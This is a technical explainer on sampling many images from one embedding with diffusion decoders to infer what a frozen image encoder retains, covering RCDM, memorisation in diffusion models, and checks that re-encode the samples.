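# Reading the invariances of a frozen image encoder from many diffusion samples of one embedding

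## What these decoders do and what they are said to show

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers train the encoder on a large collection of images and then freeze it, so its weights no longer change. Other software uses the embeddings to classify, search or compare pictures. An embedding preserves some properties of the picture and loses others, and nobody can tell which by reading the numbers. One way to find out is to train a second network, a decoder, to generate images from embeddings, and then generate many images from a single embedding. Researchers take the properties that all these images share as encoded and those that vary as discarded. Whether this inference is correct depends on the decoder as much as on the encoder.

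### Encoders, projectors and diffusion models

The frozen encoder f maps an image x to an embedding h = f(x). Most of the encoders discussed here are trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. The best-known approach makes two altered versions of a photograph, using augmentations such as cropping, rescaling or shifting the colours, and trains the encoder to bring their embeddings closer together. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would meet this objective perfectly but be useless, so each method adds something to prevent such a collapse. SimCLR (2020) and DINO (2021) are two such methods. If training succeeded completely, the encoder would be invariant to the augmentations, meaning that they would not change the embedding at all.

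During training the network has two parts. The larger part is the backbone, which in the work of 2021 and 2022 was usually a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projector takes that vector as input, and the training objective applies to the projector's output. After training, users normally discard the projector because the backbone's output works better for them. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, report that using the backbone's output instead of the projector's often raises accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. So "the DINO embedding" can mean the output of either the backbone or the projector, and training directly encourages invariance only in the projector's output.

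The decoder is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. In training, the network learns to estimate the random noise added to photographs, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to obscure the photograph completely. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it estimates. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. A conditional diffusion model also receives other information at every step, here the embedding h, and learns to use it because it helps in estimating the noise. The encoder computes the embeddings of the training photographs and stays fixed. Bordes and his co-authors named their decoder the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM).

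### Why one picture is not enough

Many images share an embedding. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, while an embedding of 2,048 numbers at 32-bit precision takes 65,536, so there are far more possible pictures than possible embeddings. But nearly all of those pictures look like television static, so the count doesn't establish that any two photographs share an embedding. That depends on what training did to the encoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, report that the mapping usually contracts, and many images, natural and unnatural, end up at the same vector.

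The set of all images with a given embedding is its level set:

L(h) = {x′ : f(x′) = h}

Two different photographs hardly ever agree to the last decimal, so in practice one allows a tolerance and accepts every x′ whose embedding lies within some small distance of h. The level set treats all its members alike, but some of them are much more common than others. The conditional distribution p(x|h) takes account of that. For an encoder without randomness, Bayes' rule gives

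p(x|h) = p(x) / p(h) if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise,

where p(x) is how common the image is in the data and p(h) is the total probability of the level set. The encoder settles which images are in. How often each of them turns up comes entirely from the data.

An ideal decoder draws from p(x|h), so it should never produce members of the level set whose probability among natural photographs is close to zero. Doctored images can be such members. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, cite earlier work in which carefully constructed noise made any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed image description. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, deliberately exclude such images. This is sensible, but it means that the samples show only the natural-looking images among those the encoder fails to distinguish.

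If the decoder returns one picture per embedding and is trained to minimise the squared difference between this picture and the original, its best output is the average of all the images in p(x|h). If a ball lies on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, the average contains two faint balls, a scene that occurs in no photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white zebra stripes, for which a plain grey image has half the Euclidean error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, call the strength of the resulting blur a useful but coarse sign of how much an embedding has lost, since it does not show which other images would have fitted.

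A sharp reconstruction also misleads because the viewer cannot tell where its details came from. If it shows a dog with a red collar, the collar may have come from the embedding or from the decoder's prior, meaning what the decoder has learned about which images are common. A hundred samples would help by showing whether the collar is consistently red, say in 97 of them, or varies, say red in 20 and blue, green or missing in the rest.

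### The reading rule and the claims inside it

Bordes and his co-authors state in their introduction that, when one embedding is sampled repeatedly, what all the samples have in common identifies what the embedding encodes, while "the aspects that vary greatly show what was not retained". *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced the encoder I-JEPA, adopted this rule but dropped the word "greatly". The omission matters because many attributes vary a little. If a dog is brown in every sample but lighter in some than in others, the embedding may encode its coat colour only coarsely.

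Even for clear cases, "encoded" and "not retained" can each mean several things, and the rule merges three claims that need different evidence.

Invariance is a property of the encoder. An encoder f is invariant to a transformation g, such as a shift in colour, if f(g·x) = f(x), meaning that an image x has the same embedding before and after.

Whether an embedding h lacks information about an attribute a depends on both the embedding and the data. It lacks that information only if I(h; a) = 0, where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about a.

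A trained decoder can neglect information that the embedding contains because it didn't learn to use that information in training. It then samples from a distribution, p_θ(x|h), that differs from the true distribution, p(x|h). This error comes from the decoder, not the encoder or the data. Nash and colleagues express the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute it directly because p(x|h) is unknown.

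Invariance does not always mean absence of information, but the two are easily confused because the standard theory presents them together. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines invariance to a nuisance n as zero mutual information between n and the representation, then gives f(g·x) = f(x) as the corresponding condition for a deterministic encoder and a group of transformations such as rotations. This condition guarantees that the encoder carries no information about the nuisance only if the nuisance varies independently of the rest of the picture. The paper partly assumes this by reserving the word "nuisance" for variables that are independent of the task. In ordinary photographs, colour and background are seldom independent of the object.

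In an invented collection of fruit photographs, half show a banana and half a tomato. 95% of the bananas are yellow and 5% are red, while 95% of the tomatoes are red and 5% are yellow. The encoder outputs a single number, 1 for the banana shape and 0 for the tomato shape. Changing a fruit's colour doesn't change the output, so the encoder is perfectly invariant to colour. Yet anyone who knows the output can guess the colour correctly 19 times out of 20, because the embedding carries about 0.71 bits of information about colour, out of a possible 1. Given the embedding of a banana, an ideal decoder makes the fruit yellow in about 95 of 100 samples, and a viewer who applies the rule concludes that the encoder records colour. That conclusion is fair as a statement about statistics but wrong about what the encoder computes.

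Suppose instead that the stem points left in half the pictures and right in the other half, whatever the fruit, and that the encoder has a second output that records the direction on a very small scale. A hastily trained decoder may never learn to use such a weak signal. Its samples then show stems pointing both ways, and under the rule, the direction counts as discarded. But the encoder is not invariant to mirroring the picture, and a probe (a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the embedding) could recover the direction without error. The samples show only that this decoder did not use the information.

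Mutual information is an average over the whole collection, whereas samples from one embedding show how an attribute is distributed for that embedding alone. The same encoder's embeddings might determine the pose of a dog but not the pose of a chair.

### From inversion to diffusion

The idea of looking at several images for one embedding is older than diffusion models. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

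‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x),

where the first term pulls the image's embedding towards the target and R penalises images that look unnatural. They showed five reconstructions of one photograph, all from the 1,000 numbers that an ImageNet classifier computes just before its class probabilities, and argued that sampling the possible reconstructions reveals the invariances. The weak part was R. It penalised extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, which says little about photographs beyond their being fairly smooth, and the setting that removed spiky artefacts also washed out the edges. Nor does anything in the procedure ensure that a given result turns up as often as it should under p(x|h).

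A trained decoder gets its prior from data instead. Dosovitskiy and Brox built several for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The first, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), was trained to minimise squared error. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the classifier's final probabilities, though the images were blurry, as expected with that loss. In 2016 they added two terms to the loss. One compared the generated image with the original in the feature space of another network, and the other rewarded images that a rival network could not distinguish from real ones, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). These terms made the images sharp, but the decoder still produced only one image per embedding.

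Rombach and colleagues later measured the effect of this using the Fréchet inception distance, which scores how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better). On animal photographs, the 2016 decoder scored 25.2 when decoding from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, close to the 23.6 of their own method. When decoding from the class probabilities, it scored 352.6, against 27.4 for theirs. The comparison comes from a competitor, but a gap that large is hard to explain by tuning. The single-image decoder performed far worse when the embedding no longer determined most of the picture.

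Achille and Soatto used generated images to look at the nuisances a network discards. They trained a network to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, with an adjustable penalty on the information stored in its weights. They also trained a GAN to turn the embeddings back into faces. As the penalty grew, the generated faces kept the hair colour, sex and expression of the original but had different backgrounds and hairstyles. The faces measured 32 by 32 pixels. The generator they describe has no noise input of its own, so each embedding yields one face, and the viewer has to compare each reconstruction with its original.

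Nash and colleagues introduced proper sampling from p(x|h). Their decoder, a PixelCNN++, generates an image one pixel value at a time, drawing each value from a distribution that depends on the earlier pixels and on h. Training maximises the probability of the real images, which also yields a bound on how much information the embedding holds. They trained a separate decoder for each of four layers in small classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the inputs. By the third layer, samples of the photographs varied a good deal but kept the colour, object structure and texture. As Bordes and colleagues point out, PixelCNN++ falls short at high resolution, and most work with it on ImageNet stayed at 32 by 32 pixels.

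Rombach and colleagues handled larger and more natural images by splitting the job in two. An autoencoder learns to compress images and restore them. An invertible network, which can run in either direction without losing information, then learns to turn the compressed code, given h, into a vector v of plain Gaussian noise. Run backwards, the network combines h with a freshly drawn v to produce a new code, which the autoencoder turns into a picture. The vector v represents whatever h lacks. A year before the RCDM paper, they also stated the rule for reading the samples, which is that preserved information stays constant across them and discarded information changes. The autoencoder limits the method, because any detail it cannot restore will be missing from every sample, whether or not the encoder kept it. The networks they examined were mainly classifiers and a face recogniser, trained with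 labels.

A GAN that Casanova and colleagues published in 2021 accepted self-supervised embeddings, but its training matched each embedding with up to 50 neighbouring images as well as its own, so its samples represent a neighbourhood much wider than the level set. Bordes and colleagues wanted images that map back as closely as possible to the original embedding. They used a single diffusion model, trained without labels, that can take embeddings from any encoder and generates images of 256 by 256 pixels. They acknowledge that a generator conditioned on class labels has many training images for each label, whereas an embedding usually has only one. Training therefore rarely shows the decoder two members of the same level set, and the variety in its samples is extrapolated from images with other embeddings.

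## Training a diffusion decoder on a frozen encoder

A decoder that generates images from embeddings trains almost like any other diffusion model, except that it also receives an embedding as input. Training pairs each embedding with only one image, so the decoder has to infer what other images with the same embedding would look like. How far an analyst can trust its samples depends on how it makes that inference and how well it learns to use the embedding.

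### The training step

Each step of training starts from one photograph x:

1. The frozen encoder computes the embedding h = f(x) of the clean photograph.
2. The training program picks a time step t at random, draws Gaussian noise ε and mixes it into the photograph: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The coefficient ᾱ_t is close to 1 at small t, where x_t is nearly the photograph, and close to 0 at large t, where x_t is nearly pure noise.
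3. The decoder takes x_t, t and h and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, h).
4. The optimiser adjusts the decoder's weights θ to bring the estimate closer to ε. The encoder's weights stay as they are.

Averaged over photographs, time steps and noise, the loss is

L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, f(x)) − ε‖².

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which introduces DiDAE, a method for editing images through the embeddings of a frozen encoder. They point out that a standard diffusion autoencoder trains its encoder together with the decoder. Joint training wouldn't work here because the encoder would learn to store whatever helps remove noise, and the samples would show the invariances of the altered encoder instead of the one under study.

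The loss gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose the embedding h determines the colour of a dog's collar, and the collar covers 1% of the picture. A decoder that ignores this information loses accuracy on only 1% of the pixels, and only at time steps where the noise hides the colour. At small t the colour is still visible in x_t, so h adds nothing. Training therefore strongly pushes the decoder to use the information in h about layout and large areas of colour, but only weakly pushes it to use the information about small details. This is one reason a decoder may ignore information that a probe can still find in the embedding.

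### What a perfect decoder would sample

Many combinations of photograph and noise can produce the same x_t. Let m be the average noise over all the combinations that fit x_t, t and h:

m = E[ε | x_t, t, h].

For any estimate g computed from the same three inputs, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[‖ε − g‖² | x_t, t, h] = E[‖ε − m‖² | x_t, t, h] + ‖m − g‖².

The cross term is zero because ε − m averages to zero. The first term does not depend on g, and the second is zero only when g = m, so the loss is smallest when the decoder outputs the conditional mean of the noise.

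That mean is enough to sample from the whole distribution. The noisy versions of the images in p(x|h) have a density p_t(x_t|h), which is p(x|h) shrunk by √ᾱ_t and blurred with Gaussian noise. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log p_t(x_t|h) = −m / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

This gradient, called the score, is the critical unknown in running the noising process backwards (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023, *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*). A sampler that starts from pure noise and follows the exact score in small enough steps produces images distributed as p(x|h).

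The single-image decoders of 2015 also minimised a squared error, and their pictures were blurred. A diffusion decoder averages too, but over fewer images as the noise decreases. In the earlier example, a ball lies on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half. At large t the estimate corresponds to two faint balls. But each step moves the picture only slightly towards that average, and the random noise leaves it resembling one scene a little more than the other. The next estimate gives that scene more weight, and near the end only one scene still fits x_t. Half the runs end with a sharp ball on the left and half with one on the right.

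The decoder models p(x|h) for its own training data, which may differ from the encoder's training data and from the images an analyst wants to study. Bordes and colleagues used a DINO encoder trained on ImageNet to embed segmentation masks from Cityscapes, which are flat colour maps that mark the cars, roads and buildings in street scenes. A decoder trained on ImageNet reconstructed the masks poorly from these embeddings, but one trained on masks reconstructed them almost exactly, so the embeddings did contain the necessary information. Bordes and colleagues advise training or fine-tuning the decoder on the images one wants to study.

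A narrow training set can also mislead in the other direction, by making an attribute look encoded when it is not. In the preliminary study *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained one decoder on photographs of churches and another on celebrity faces, both conditioned on 768-dimensional DINO embeddings. An ideal decoder trained only on faces produces a face every time, whatever the embedding contains, so its samples are no evidence that DINO encodes the presence of a face. An attribute has to vary in the training data before its constancy across samples counts as evidence that the embedding encodes it.

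### How RCDM takes in the embedding

Bordes and colleagues built RCDM from the Ablated Diffusion Model (ADM), which Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021. Its network is a U-Net. Convolutional layers shrink the noisy image to a coarse grid and then enlarge it again, and shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. ADM normalises the activations inside the network with a method called group normalisation. RCDM replaces those layers with conditional batch normalisation, which brings each channel a to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training batch and then applies a scale and a shift computed from h:

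a → γ(h) · (a − μ)/σ + β(h).

This happens in every residual block, so the embedding influences the picture at every resolution. The scale and shift are the same at all positions in the image.

A fully connected layer first reduces h from 2,048 numbers to 512. This linear map sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so changing h along any of them cannot alter the samples. Training determines which directions are lost, presumably those that help least in removing noise. Little information may be lost in practice. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal et al., 2022) reports that for CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, 319 of 1,024 principal components reproduce the embeddings with less than 1% mean squared error. But a very small signal, like the stem direction in the fruit example, could fall entirely within that error.

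ADM already took in class labels by adding a label vector to the time-step vector. Bordes and colleagues also tried adding h in this way, using a linear layer to bring it to the right size. They saw no significant difference between these samples and those made with batch normalisation, though they compared them by eye, for one encoder (the DINO backbone) at 128 by 128 pixels. They used batch normalisation for most experiments to make a fair comparison with IC-GAN, the generator by Casanova and colleagues, which also used it.

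RCDM is trained without labels, and in keeping with this it does not use classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol's technique in which a classifier's gradient pushes each step towards images that the classifier rates as more probable. Guidance would have required a classifier trained on noisy images, and retraining the self-supervised encoders for this would have taken too much compute. Guidance would also have made the samples more typical and less varied than samples from p(x|h), so attributes would have looked more firmly encoded than they are.

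Each representation needs its own decoder. For SimCLR, DINO and the other methods, Bordes and colleagues trained one on the backbone output and another on the projector output. Comparing two encoders therefore means comparing two encoder-decoder pairs. Using the same architecture and training images removes many of the differences between the decoders, but an embedding whose information is easy to extract will still get a better decoder than one that holds just as much information in a form that is harder to extract.

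### Decoders built for other purposes

Most later decoders come from people who wanted to generate or edit images, and their design choices serve that aim.

Ramesh and colleagues' system, unCLIP, turns captions into pictures by way of CLIP embeddings. Its decoder adds the CLIP embedding to the time-step vector, as in RCDM's alternative route, and also converts it into four extra tokens that join the encoded caption as context. Training blanks out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time, so the network also learns to estimate noise without them. This makes classifier-free guidance possible, which exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the condition during sampling. An analyst can leave guidance off. The caption is a more serious complication, because a decoder that receives both inputs samples from p(x | h, caption), and whatever the samples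 share may come from the caption. The decoder produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge them to 256 and then 1,024 pixels without access to the CLIP embedding. Texture too fine to appear in the 64-pixel image therefore comes from the upsamplers and is not evidence of what CLIP encodes.

RCG, from *Self-conditioned Image Generation via Generating Representations* by Li, Katabi and He (2023), is designed to generate good images without labels. A small diffusion model produces an embedding, and a second generator turns it into a picture. The embeddings are 256-number projector outputs from MoCo v3, another self-supervised encoder. For the second generator, Li and colleagues tried ADM, then a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from an autoencoder's compressed code instead of pixels. They also tried MAGE, which fills in masked pieces of an image and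 is not a diffusion model. Their best system used MAGE and reached a Fréchet inception distance of 3.56 on ImageNet, compared with 19.0 for RCDM.

Such scores are a poor way to rank encoders because they measure the whole system, including the part that generates embeddings, and a richer embedding may well be harder to generate. In RCG's tests, MoCo v3 gave a distance of 5.07 and DINO 7.53, but widening the MoCo v3 projector from 256 to 768 dimensions worsened its distance to 6.10. RCG does show that quite different generators can use a self-supervised embedding in place of a label.

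Training a generator from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) instead kept a small version of Stable Diffusion frozen and attached a ControlNet, a set of trainable copies of the model's blocks whose outputs are added to those of the originals. The connecting layers start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified image generator. Three passes over ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two NVIDIA L40 GPUs, depending on the encoder, but they trained about five times as many models before settling on this set-up. The encoders were ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2), not self-supervised networks.

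With this shortcut, the loss is still the noise-prediction loss, so its minimum is still p(x|h) on ImageNet. But after only three passes over the data with most of the weights frozen, the model may not reach that minimum. Where h doesn't determine a detail, the samples may instead follow what Stable Diffusion learned from its own training images. They may also follow the text prompt, since FeatInv always uses the same one, which asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. If every sample has flattering light, the prompt is as plausible an explanation as the encoder.

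Bender and colleagues chose a different decoder for each kind of image. For synthetic pictures and faces, they trained a diffusion model directly on pixels, at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128. The embedding scales the model's normalised activations, much as in RCDM. This design is the easiest to interpret because the sampler generates pixels without an autoencoder. For microscope images of tissue, they had only about 1,000 training patches, too few to train a usable decoder from scratch, so they fine-tuned a latent diffusion model pretrained on histopathology images. For ImageNet, they used a representation autoencoder, which works on a grid of embedding vectors.

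### One vector or a grid of vectors

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each, about 100,000 numbers in all. The usual embedding is the average of the 49 vectors. Two images with the same grid have the same average, so the level set of the grid lies inside the level set of the average. Many different grids share an average, since swapping the vectors at two positions, for example, leaves it unchanged. If samples from the averaged vector show a dog on the left in some and on the right in others, the averaging may have removed the position, and the convolutional layers before it may still have recorded it.

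Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. The summary vector is often an additional token rather than an average of the patch tokens, so it can contain information that the final patch tokens lack.

The output to study is the one the application uses. Image search normally compares summary vectors, while software that outlines objects needs the grid. Neukirch and colleagues argue that averaged vectors are too coarse for many purposes, and their decoders matched the original features far more closely when given the grid. But they fed in each averaged vector by copying it to every position of the grid and reusing the same ControlNet, so this comparison didn't test RCDM's method of scaling and shifting channels.

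How the grid enters the network can determine whether the decoder works. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) fed encoder features into a diffusion transformer in different ways. Replacing an intermediate layer's activations with the features ruined the images, giving a Fréchet inception distance of 212.5. Feeding the features into the attention layers helped, but only when they went into the "values", the content that positions pass to each other, and not into the "queries" and "keys", which determine which positions exchange content. Bordes and colleagues' finding that two routes gave similar samples should therefore not be assumed to apply to transformers and grids.

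*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) extended this work to a newer encoder, DINOv2. It trained a transformer to reconstruct pixels from the frozen encoder's patch tokens. The Fréchet distance between reconstructions and originals was 0.49 for the base-size encoder and 0.52 for the small one, better than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The patch tokens evidently retain much fine detail, although DINOv2 was not trained to reconstruct pixels. However, the Fréchet distance compares whole sets of images, so a decoder can score well by inventing plausible fur that does not match the photograph.

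A reconstruction network of this kind returns one picture per grid, so it cannot reveal invariances by itself. To generate many pictures from one embedding, Bender and colleagues trained a pixel decoder on CLIP's 16 by 16 grid of patch tokens, then trained a 1.24-billion-parameter diffusion transformer to generate such grids from CLIP's 768-number summary vector. Repeated sampling shows which properties the summary vector does not determine, but only among those that the patch tokens record. If the tokens lack a property, the pixel decoder fills it in the same way every time it receives the same grid, so the samples understate how much that property could vary.

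The choice of encoder layers also matters. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) combined the last several layers of a frozen encoder instead of using only the last, which improved the balance between faithful reconstruction and good generation. It also obtained better generation with the large DINOv3 encoder. But an analyst who decodes several layers together learns about a richer embedding than the final-layer output that most applications receive.

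The newest encoders may differ from the ResNet-50s of 2021. According to *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), DINOv3 particularly improves the features of individual patches, and SigLIP 2, which learns from images and text, adds captioning, self-distillation and masked-patch prediction to its predecessor's training. These objectives reward local detail, so an invariance found in the averaged vector of an older encoder has to be tested again on the newer ones.

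### One training image per embedding

The argument that a perfect decoder samples p(x|h) relies on an unlimited supply of photographs. A real training set is a finite list x_1, …, x_N, and Gu and colleagues give the noise estimate that exactly minimizes the loss in that case. It is a weighted average over the training images, with more weight on those close to x_t, and a sampler that uses it can only produce copies of training images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) note in *Beyond Sample Copying* that when the model is given a condition, the average includes only the training images that meet it.

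If x_i is the only training image with embedding h_i, the average has one member and the best estimate is

ε*(x_t, t, h_i) = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_i) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

The sampler returns x_i whatever the starting noise, so a hundred samples would all be the same photograph. An analyst who followed the reading rule would conclude that the encoder had recorded every detail in it.

The formula is undefined for a photograph outside the training set, because no training image has its embedding. The loss doesn't directly constrain the decoder at that embedding, so the decoder's output there depends on how smoothly it changes between training embeddings.

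Suppose an encoder outputs a single number and ignores which way a dog is facing. Photograph A, of a dog facing left, has the embedding 0.500, and photograph B, of a dog facing right, has the embedding 0.501 because the lighting differs slightly. If the decoder's output hardly changes when the embedding changes by 0.01, it must give nearly the same output for both photographs. Its samples then face left about half the time, which is correct because the encoder ignores direction. If the decoder can distinguish embeddings 0.0001 apart, it can fit each photograph separately, and every sample from 0.500 faces left, which wrongly suggests that the embedding encodes direction.

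If the gap of 0.001 does record the direction, the smoother decoder's mixed samples are wrong and the sharper decoder's consistent samples are right. How smooth the decoder should be therefore depends on how finely the encoder records information, which the experiment was meant to determine.

Bordes and colleagues give reasons to think that RCDM does not merely copy its training images. It produced sensible images from validation photographs, from sketches and cartoons unlike anything in ImageNet, and from embeddings halfway between those of two photographs. The training images nearest to its samples were also clearly different pictures. These results make wholesale copying very unlikely, but they do not establish that the samples vary by the right amount.

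### Experiments on memorisation

Gu and colleagues measured how close real diffusion models come to the copying optimum. They trained the EDM diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They found no copies when they trained on all 50,000 images, but over 90% of samples were copies when they trained on 1,000 images for ten times the usual length. Making the network 2.5 times as wide raised the number of images it could memorise to this extent from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Reducing the resolution to 8 by 8 pixels also raised the number, to about 8,000.

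In their most relevant experiment, they gave the training images random labels. With all 50,000 images, more than 65% of the samples were copies, up from none before. A random label can help the model only by narrowing down which training images it belongs to, and the model evidently learned to use it that way.

An embedding of 2,048 numbers also identifies its training image, so RCDM could have the same problem, but this result doesn't estimate how severe it would be. With random labels, knowing the image for one label doesn't help the model predict the image for another. Photographs with similar embeddings usually look alike, so the decoder can reduce its loss on many of them at once by learning what they have in common. ImageNet also has over a million training images, at a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels.

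Outright copying is only the extreme case. Kaiser and Kollmann compared the error that diffusion models make in recovering noisy training images with the error on noisy validation images, at each noise level σ:

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ).

This relative gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and it was widest at intermediate noise levels. To explain it, they analysed a toy model whose training points lie on a circle. A perfect denoiser reproduces the training points, while one with a controlled amount of error fills in the circle between them. The toy model predicts that stronger guidance widens the gap. Kaiser and Kollmann point out that it also predicts a wider gap when classes are finer, because each class then contains fewer training points. Conditioning on the embedding itself is the extreme case, with one image per class.

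An embedding decoder's validation error takes little compute to monitor. By the decomposition given earlier, it equals a fixed minimum, set by the encoder and the data, plus the average squared distance between the decoder's estimates and the ideal ones. Among decoders for the same encoder, the one with the lowest validation error is therefore closest to p(x|h) in this sense. The error can't be used to compare decoders for different encoders this way, because a more informative embedding lowers the minimum. A low validation error also doesn't rule out memorization. Kaiser and Kollmann cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which the error on held-out data was still improving while the generated samples were already moving closer to the training set.

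Text-to-image models show the same link between specific conditions and copying. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Somepalli and colleagues identified very specific captions as a major cause, and that they proposed training with several captions per image and randomly altering the words. The counterpart for embeddings would be to add Gaussian noise of size s to h during training. A noisy embedding h̃ could then have come from several training images, and the exact minimum of the loss would no longer return a single photograph. It would return training image x_j with probability proportional to

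exp(−‖h̃ − h_j‖² / 2s²).

The noise explicitly sets how closely an image's embedding must match to belong to the level set, which would otherwise depend on the smoothness of the network. But any image property that changes the embedding by much less than s will vary across the samples as though the encoder had discarded it.

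## Checking that the samples match the embedding and cover its possibilities

Reading invariances from samples depends on two conditions. Every sample must have nearly the same embedding as the original photograph, since otherwise the samples may differ only because their embeddings do. The samples must also show each possibility about as often as it occurs among natural photographs with that embedding. A decoder can meet either condition and fail the other. If it always returns the same dog with a red collar, every sample may match the embedding, but the viewer never learns that the collar could have been blue. If it ignores the embedding and generates random photographs, the samples vary, but nearly all of them have the wrong embedding. The papers that introduced RCDM and FeatInv check in several ways that samples match the embedding, but they don't check the proportions.

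### Re-encoding the samples

The direct way to check the match is to re-encode each generated image x′ and measure the distance ‖f(x′) − h‖ between its embedding and the embedding h given to the decoder. A small distance is evidence that the decoder learned to use h, because the training loss compares noise estimates and never uses the embedding of a generated image. But the scale of these distances varies between encoders, so the raw distance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

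Bordes and colleagues therefore used ranks. They generated samples from the embeddings of ImageNet validation photographs, re-encoded the samples, and sorted the 50,000 validation photographs by their distance from each sample's embedding. The original photograph has rank 1 if it is the nearest. They report the mean rank and the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank), which equals 1 if the original always comes first. SwAV and Barlow Twins, in the table below, are two more self-supervised methods from the same period.

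| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

For the self-supervised encoders, the original was almost always the photograph nearest to the sample. For the encoder trained with class labels, it was nearest for between 38% and 69% of the samples. This range comes from the mean reciprocal rank, to which a sample contributes 1 if the original is nearest and at most 1/2 otherwise.

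Bordes and colleagues attribute the supervised result to the encoder. Training with labels draws photographs of the same class towards similar embeddings, while self-supervised training pushes different photographs apart, so the same small error is more likely to change the nearest neighbour of a supervised embedding. This explanation is plausible, and it means that ranks cannot show which of two encoders has the better decoder. For a sample whose embedding is 0.2 away from h, the original photograph still ranks first if the nearest other photograph is 1.0 away from h, but it may well lose first place if that other photograph is only 0.1 away.

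### What a rank of 1 leaves open

A rank of 1 means only that no other photograph in the pool is closer to the sample than the original is. The pool doesn't contain the same dog with a different collar. If the nearest other photograph is 1.0 away from h, any sample within 0.5 of h ranks the original first. If changing the collar from red to blue moves the embedding by 0.05, a decoder could get the collar colour wrong in every sample and still score perfectly, even though the embedding records the colour. A decoder would also score perfectly if it always returned the same image, whether that was the original or another member of the level set.

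Bordes and colleagues also measured distances from one photograph in DINO's embedding space and from one in the output space of SimCLR's projector. In each case, they measured the distance to random validation images, images of the same class, the photograph's nearest neighbours in the training set, and altered copies of the photograph, including flipped, cropped, recoloured and greyscale ones. In both spaces, the decoder's samples were closer to the photograph than any of these.

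The training neighbours are a stricter comparison than the validation pool because they are chosen from over a million photographs. The altered copies are more informative still, since they show the same scene and self-supervised training brings the embeddings of such copies together. The differences between the samples and the original photograph affected the embedding less than these alterations did. An analyst interested in the collar could add a copy of the photograph with only the collar recoloured. If the samples are farther from h than that copy is, they don't match h closely enough to settle whether the embedding records the collar.

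Bordes and colleagues gave the same SwAV embedding to RCDM and to IC-GAN, a generator that learns from whole neighbourhoods of images. IC-GAN's samples varied more than RCDM's but were much further from the embedding. Part of their variation comes from images with other embeddings, so an analyst who applied the reading rule to them would overestimate how much SwAV discards.

Neukirch and colleagues re-encoded 10,000 FeatInv samples for each decoder and compared the resulting vectors with the originals at each grid position. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.40 for ResNet-50, 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt. When they gave the decoders only the average of the grid, the median fell to between 0.09 and 0.18. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since many grids have the same average.

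Class predictions are a fairer test of the decoders that received the average. These classifiers average the grid before they predict a class, so two images with the same average must get the same prediction. The sample's top prediction matched the original's in only 22% of cases for ResNet-50, 18% for ConvNeXt and 23% for SwinV2. More than three quarters of the samples missed the level set by enough to change the predicted class, so we can learn little about the encoders from their variation. This is a failure of FeatInv's set-up for averaged vectors and may not apply to RCDM, which takes in the vector differently.

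### Encoder-specific matches and copies

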